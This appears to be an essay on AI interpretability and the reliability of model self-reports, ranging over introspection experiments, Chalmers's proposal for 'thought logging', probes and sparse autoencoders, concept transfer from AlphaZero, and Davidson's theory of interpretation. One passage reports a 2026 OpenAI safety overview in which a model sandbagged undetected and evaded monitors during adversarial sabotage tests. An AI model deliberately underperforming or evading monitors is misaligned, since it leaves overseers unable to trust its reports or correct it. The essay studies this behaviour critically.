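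In 45 of 120 comparisons, the results differed significantly in the direction the scores rewarded. But the differences were small, and more than half of them came from the sentences about feelings. On those sentences, measured positivity at the middle layer rose in all three conditions, even when the score rewarded the opposite. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control.

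Lindsey had found a clearer effect when he told models to think about aquariums while writing out an unrelated sentence. The models represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to think about them. But that instruction names the target, so a model may only need to process the prompt in the ordinary way. In the neurofeedback test, it would have to discover the target from the scores and then change its activations without changing its words. Failure at this is weak evidence about whether a model can report a state, since a man may know that he is hungry and be unable to stop his hunger by trying. Aoki and colleagues also note that failure on their task does not prove that the models lack the ability.

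### "Did you mean to say that?"

In another of Lindsey's experiments, a single reply could contain both a grounded report and a confabulated one. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said it was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for bread before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the answer, did not have the same effect.

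The model's reply therefore depended on what the network had been computing before the word appeared. The reply could still be false, since Lindsey had planted both the word and the apparent intention. When the model accepted "bread" as its own, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, in an attempt to make sense of it.

The injection worked best here at a layer just over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer best for detecting injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way through, had no such effect. Lindsey infers that the two kinds of report use different mechanisms, and Gemma's use of separate mechanisms for detecting and naming supports the same conclusion. A model that is good at one kind of report may be bad at another, so researchers have to test each kind separately.

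So far, the most credible self-reports are quite narrow. If one of the tested models reports an injected thought in a setting with few false alarms and an ordinary prompt, its internal state has probably been disturbed. Its answer about whether it meant to say a word also deserves some weight. Its identification of the injected thought deserves less, especially if it answers "apple". Opus 4.1 sometimes also described what an injection felt like, but Lindsey had no way to check those descriptions. There is no good reason to believe the temperature reports or Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the one.

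None of these tests covers a model that recommends a hotel and says it did so because of the price. The closest evidence comes from Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation, because nobody could guess random weights from common sense. But as Singh and colleagues point out, the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing each decision as they made it. If so, a model could correctly report that it generally puts price first but still be wrong about why it recommended this hotel, which it might have chosen because it was at the top of the list.

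## What would count as understanding, in both directions

Suppose a user has learned not to rely on the hotel model's explanation that it chooses by price. After studying its recommendations for a month instead, she says she understands the model: it recommends whichever hotel is listed first. Someone who doubts her could ask her to predict its next recommendation, find the part of the network that tracks list position, show that changing that part changes the recommendations, or apply the model's concepts to new cases herself. She could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

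### Four tests

Prediction is the easiest test to set. If she correctly predicts the model's choice for 95 of 100 new lists, she has found a pattern that extends beyond the cases she studied. But she could also predict every choice by running a copy of the network, without learning why it makes those choices. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its actions better than talk of beliefs and goals, but argues that it leaves out the system's reasons and misses generalisations. Her rule may also work by accident. If the website sorts hotels by price, "first on the list" and "cheapest" always pick out the same hotel. Prediction is better evidence of understanding when the predictor uses something much simpler than the system, as Smolin and Wilder did with their single number, and when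 rival explanations predict different choices in the new cases.

An engineer could look inside the network for a pattern of activity that appears whenever the chosen hotel is at the top of the list. Finding one would show that the network contains information about list position, but not that it uses this information to choose. A language model has to keep track of word order to process a sentence, so the engineer might find a similar pattern in a model that chose purely by price.

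If she changes the pattern and the model switches to the third hotel, she has better evidence, because the pattern or something connected to it affects the choice. But people can operate things they do not understand. A man who turns his thermostat up to 30 degrees gets a warmer house, as he expected, even if he wrongly believes that a higher setting makes the boiler burn hotter.

The remaining test is whether a person can learn to use the system's concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a version in which a person learns, by talking with a model, that its concept of a good response favors flowery language. The researchers then show her new responses and check whether she can predict which ones the model would rate as good. If she can, she has learned something that extends to new cases. Her concept might still differ from the model's,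 even if the two have agreed so far. For instance, she might be counting adjectives while the model responds to rare words.

### From computations to beliefs

Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or thinking it 50 per cent likely. He argues that finding out which concepts are active in a network is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents banks as often refusing loans to some group may believe that they do, or may have this as a goal.

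Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on. Lewis allowed himself all the physical facts about Karl, which nobody could collect in practice. Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts about a system, which include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings. Engineers can know nearly all of this about a neural network, and they can run it again to find out what it would do under other conditions.

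To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

An interpreter who knows the computational facts still needs a theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two principles in most such theories. According to the principle of information, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. For example, some brain cells represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. According to the principle of use, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to.

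The hotel model shows why an interpreter may need both information and use. Suppose one pattern of activity becomes stronger for hotels that are cheap and near the top of the list. On a website that sorts by price, the engineer cannot tell from this correlation whether the pattern represents price or position, so she strengthens it artificially. If the model begins to write about bargains and recommends cheaper hotels from further down a shuffled list, the pattern probably represents price. Chalmers reports a common view that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, and that use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves several interpretations open.

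According to one principle of use, a system wants an outcome, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. This rules out the reversed account, on which a good chess program is trying to lose. Chalmers thinks a principle like this is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. If he is right, looking inside the network gives the interpreter much more evidence than Davidson's interpreter had, but she still needs charity to interpret it.

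### Thought logging

Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a "thought logging" system, which would take the computational facts about an AI system and list its attitudes as they change. His own short example is about a chess program. A log for the hotel model might look like this:

- Goal: the user gets the cheapest room.
- Judgement (credence 0.9): the Abbey is the cheapest hotel on the list.
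- Goal: I recommend the Abbey.
- Action: I recommend the Abbey.

Credence is degree of belief, from 0 to 1. No log of attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and endlessly many similar claims. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones, or letting people search for those that interest them.

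Even if every line of this log were correct, the user could still misunderstand the recommendation. The model might judge the Abbey cheapest but recommend it because it is first on the list. Chalmers therefore also wants "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and "mechanism logging", which would identify the internal processes responsible.

Lewis planned to state each of Karl's beliefs in a sentence of our language or his. Chalmers allows for contents that neither language can express, and thinks we may need new notation to record them, perhaps imperfectly. For example, a mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate even if it is not built like a sentence. Davidson might ask how we could know that an untranslatable state has any content. The principles of information and use suggest that if the map changes when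 someone moves the walls, and the mouse steers by it, we have reason to think the map represents the walls, even though we cannot put all of its content into words.

### What existing methods can put in the log

Chalmers reviewed the main methods as they stood in early 2025. In causal tracing, researchers try to find where a network stores a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original activations in different places to see where the answer returned. Apart from the last step before the output, restoring them in a middle layer had the most effect. By altering such a layer, researchers can make a model say that the tower is in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it.

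Chalmers points out that this apparent change of belief is fragile. Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but the altered model does not. The method also seems to depend on particular words, since it treats "cheese" and the French "fromage" separately. It tests one fact at a time, and researchers have to choose that fact in advance, so they could not use it to discover a belief that nobody had thought of. It also does not yet apply to goals or probabilities.

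Another method uses a probe, such as the program that Li and colleagues trained to read the Othello board from a network's activations. When they changed the activations so that the probe detected a white piece in place of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board, which is evidence that the network used the information the probe had read. But researchers can train a probe only if they already know the right answers, which is easy for a board game and much harder for most of what people discuss with a chatbot.

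A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a very long list of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers do not have to choose the concepts beforehand. Adly Templeton and colleagues built one with 34 million units for Claude 3 Sonnet, with around 100 active at any time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively, though other bridges could also activate the unit. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, with Claude itself doing the interpreting. Most of these units correspond at best to concepts, so a log built from them might contain "hotel", "cheap" and "Abbey" without recording what the model believed about the Abbey.

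A model's written reasoning is the closest thing to a ready-made thought log, because it is already in sentences and may include goals and probabilities. Chalmers warns that it often misrepresents the processes inside the network and leaves out a great deal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, gives another reason for caution. It reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

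OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Although the tests don't show that Astra ordinarily conceals anything, they do show that a reader of its reasoning has to assume it isn't trying to mislead her, much as Lewis's interpreter assumes that Karl is trying to speak truly. She can't check that assumption by reading more of the same text.

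### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program built by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles.

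Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible sequences of moves. The researchers recorded the network's activations at each step of the sequence it preferred, z⁺, and of one it considered worse, z⁻. They then looked for a list of numbers, v, such that at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. Many lists satisfy the condition, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to set most entries to zero and removes what is irrelevant to the concept.

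They kept a candidate concept only if it could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play by it, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's own games did not describe them consistently better than patterns from human games. This second test is a reasonable measure of novelty, though a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

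Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The researchers then showed them the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, but without naming or explaining the concepts. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
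|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their figures imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

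In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to develop it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles, having solved none before.

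It is less clear that the grandmaster learned AlphaZero's concept. The researchers could describe the concept only roughly, and they admit it is hard to say what its puzzles have in common. This need not count against the grandmaster, since people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. But the puzzles may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this strength already search for such moves.

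A control group could have helped settle the matter. The researchers trained some earlier versions of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the first group improved more. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters. If players who had studied one concept did equally well on puzzles for another, the general lesson would explain their improvement.

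The scoring may also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one. They may have recognised the idea without trusting it. The earlier version also reports that strengthening the list of numbers for a familiar strategic theme could help AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, especially when the list had identified the theme accurately in other positions. This supports the method, but the test used concepts that people already had.

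### Learning from a machine

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard for machine learning that included human learning. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, a weak machine learner gets better at prediction by learning from data. An ultra-strong one also communicates what it has learned in a form that makes people perform better than they could by studying the data alone. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues demonstrated ultra-strong learning in 2018. Their participants could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases once they had the definition a program had learned.

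That definition was in symbols that people could read, whereas AlphaZero's concepts were lists of numbers. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) bears on whether a language model can turn what a machine has learned into a useful lesson. It describes a study of a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Some participants taught themselves, which provided a comparison that the chess study lacked. Others received explanations written by a language model or short explanations by an expert. They all practised on electrical circuits and then took tests in two related domains. The language model's explanations did not yet suffice to teach the strategy.

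Some machine discoveries may be useful even if people learn nothing from them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts AlphaZero and the Go program AlphaGo, which have given players new intuitions, with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures better than people can. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions but have not yet gained new intuitions from its discoveries.

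### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines will also need new words. Researchers who find a part of a network that responds to positive and negative reviews tend to call it a "sentiment" unit and assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new name would remind them that it probably differs. One objection is that a long description in ordinary English would do as well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that without the word "house", we would have to repeat its description each time and could not easily form words such as "houseboat". They accept that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it.

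Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They added an invented word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, until using it in a request produced the intended kind of answer, such as a single sentence. They did this for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the examples it was supposed to imitate.

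The researchers then asked the model what the words meant. It described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although nobody had trained it on a description. The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them into a prompt in place of the invented word. Descriptions that another model had compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions produced, on average, 83 per cent of the intended change. The best single-word synonyms produced 39 per cent.

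A description can pass this check without being a good definition. The description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. It produced answers that were even more wrong than the examples, at 127 per cent of the intended change. A reader would learn from it how to get bad answers, but little about what the examples had in common.

The most surprising synonym was "lack", which Gemma offered for the invented word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never seen the invented word, but the same request cut its median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. Unlike the unreadable strings that models can interpret, though, "lack" is an ordinary English word, and a person who received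 the same odd request might also answer briefly. Testing people would show how far the synonym is machine-only.

Most of these words stood for concepts the researchers already had. The exception was a word they trained for answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer, which nobody can tell by reading them. Requests with this word succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The researchers can therefore ask for such answers without knowing what makes them probable. One could test whether they had also learned the concept by showing them new pairs of answers and asking which one Gemini would rate as more probable.

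### Mrs Malaprop

In a conversation, the person has to understand the system, and the system has to understand the person. Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* explains how two speakers can understand each other even when one of them uses words wrongly. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a play by Sheridan, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Her listeners understand her, although they couldn't have found her meaning in a dictionary.

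Davidson distinguishes a listener's prior theory, which is how he is prepared to interpret a speaker, from his passing theory, which is how he actually interprets her on this occasion. The speaker's prior theory is what she believes about how he is prepared to interpret her, and her passing theory is how she intends him to interpret her now. They understand each other completely when their passing theories coincide, even if their prior theories differ, as they do when someone first meets Mrs Malaprop.

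A speaker cannot mean whatever she likes by her words, because she must expect her listener to be able to work out what she means. In Lewis Carroll's story, Humpty Dumpty claims that by "glory" he means "a nice knockdown argument". Davidson denies that he means this, because Humpty Dumpty knows that Alice cannot guess it. The philosopher Keith Donnellan could end a reply to a critic with "There's glory for you" and mean "There's a nice knockdown argument for you", because his readers knew that he and the critic had been arguing about Humpty Dumpty.

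Davidson concluded that what people share when they communicate is not something they learned beforehand, and that there is no such thing as a language as many philosophers have understood it. Lepore and Ludwig report Michael Dummett's objection that this conclusion would undercut Davidson's own programme in the philosophy of language, and suggest that Davidson and Dummett often misunderstood each other. Davidson accepted that arriving at a passing theory requires prior learning, but he thought it also requires "wit, luck, and wisdom".

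A listener who adopts a new meaning must also adopt its consequences. If "epitaph" now means epithet, it has to mean that in every sentence where the speaker uses it that way, including negative ones. Hewitt and colleagues found that Gemma met this requirement fairly well with their invented words, since it could follow requests that combined two of them or negated one. But they had trained those words into the model. Learning a word during a conversation is closer to forming a passing theory, and they tested this by putting ten examples of an invented word's use in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well, while Gemma did far worse than it had with training.

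### A quiet hotel

These examples were all correct and the word was new, so there was no misunderstanding for the model to notice. Suppose instead that a user asks for a quiet hotel, meaning one away from traffic. The model takes "quiet" to mean having few guests and recommends an empty motel beside a motorway. She replies that she would never get any sleep there. If the model apologizes but recommends another empty roadside motel, it hasn't repaired the misunderstanding. To do that, it has to treat her reply as evidence of what she meant by "quiet", and not only as a complaint about this motel. It should then use the word in her sense, for example by calling a full hotel in a park quieter than an empty one by an airport.

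The model also has to notice when she misunderstands its words. If it tells her that breakfast is available, meaning for an extra charge, and she replies that she'll book because breakfast is free, it should correct her before she does. On Davidson's account, a speaker's passing theory is the way the speaker intends to be interpreted. If language models have no intentions, then strictly speaking the model has no passing theory for hers to match. We can still test whether its choice of words depends on how she has interpreted its earlier ones.

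The replies to "Give me a lack answer" are a small piece of evidence about whether models notice when they don't understand a term. In the two replies that Hewitt and colleagues print, both models give a very short tiramisu recipe without asking what a lack answer is. Guessing was harmless there, but it would not be if the user were about to pay for a room.

A better test would include some requests where the two senses of "quiet" lead to different hotels and others where both lead to the same one. A model that asks what the user means every time is merely cautious, while one that asks mainly when the hotels would differ can tell when a misunderstanding would matter. The tester could then correct the model and ask for a quiet hotel in another city, to see whether the correction carries over. The tester could also give it a correction that makes no sense in context, since a model that accepts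 every correction isn't working out what the user means.

Even if the model passes, the user may not know why it recommended the Abbey. They may agree on what "cheapest" means, yet the model's claim to have chosen by price may be false. The agreement also usually lasts longer for the user than for the model. Davidson observed that as two people talk, their prior theories become more alike. After this conversation, the user remembers that the model takes "quiet" to mean uncrowded and can word her next request accordingly, but the model will usually go back to its old reading of the word.
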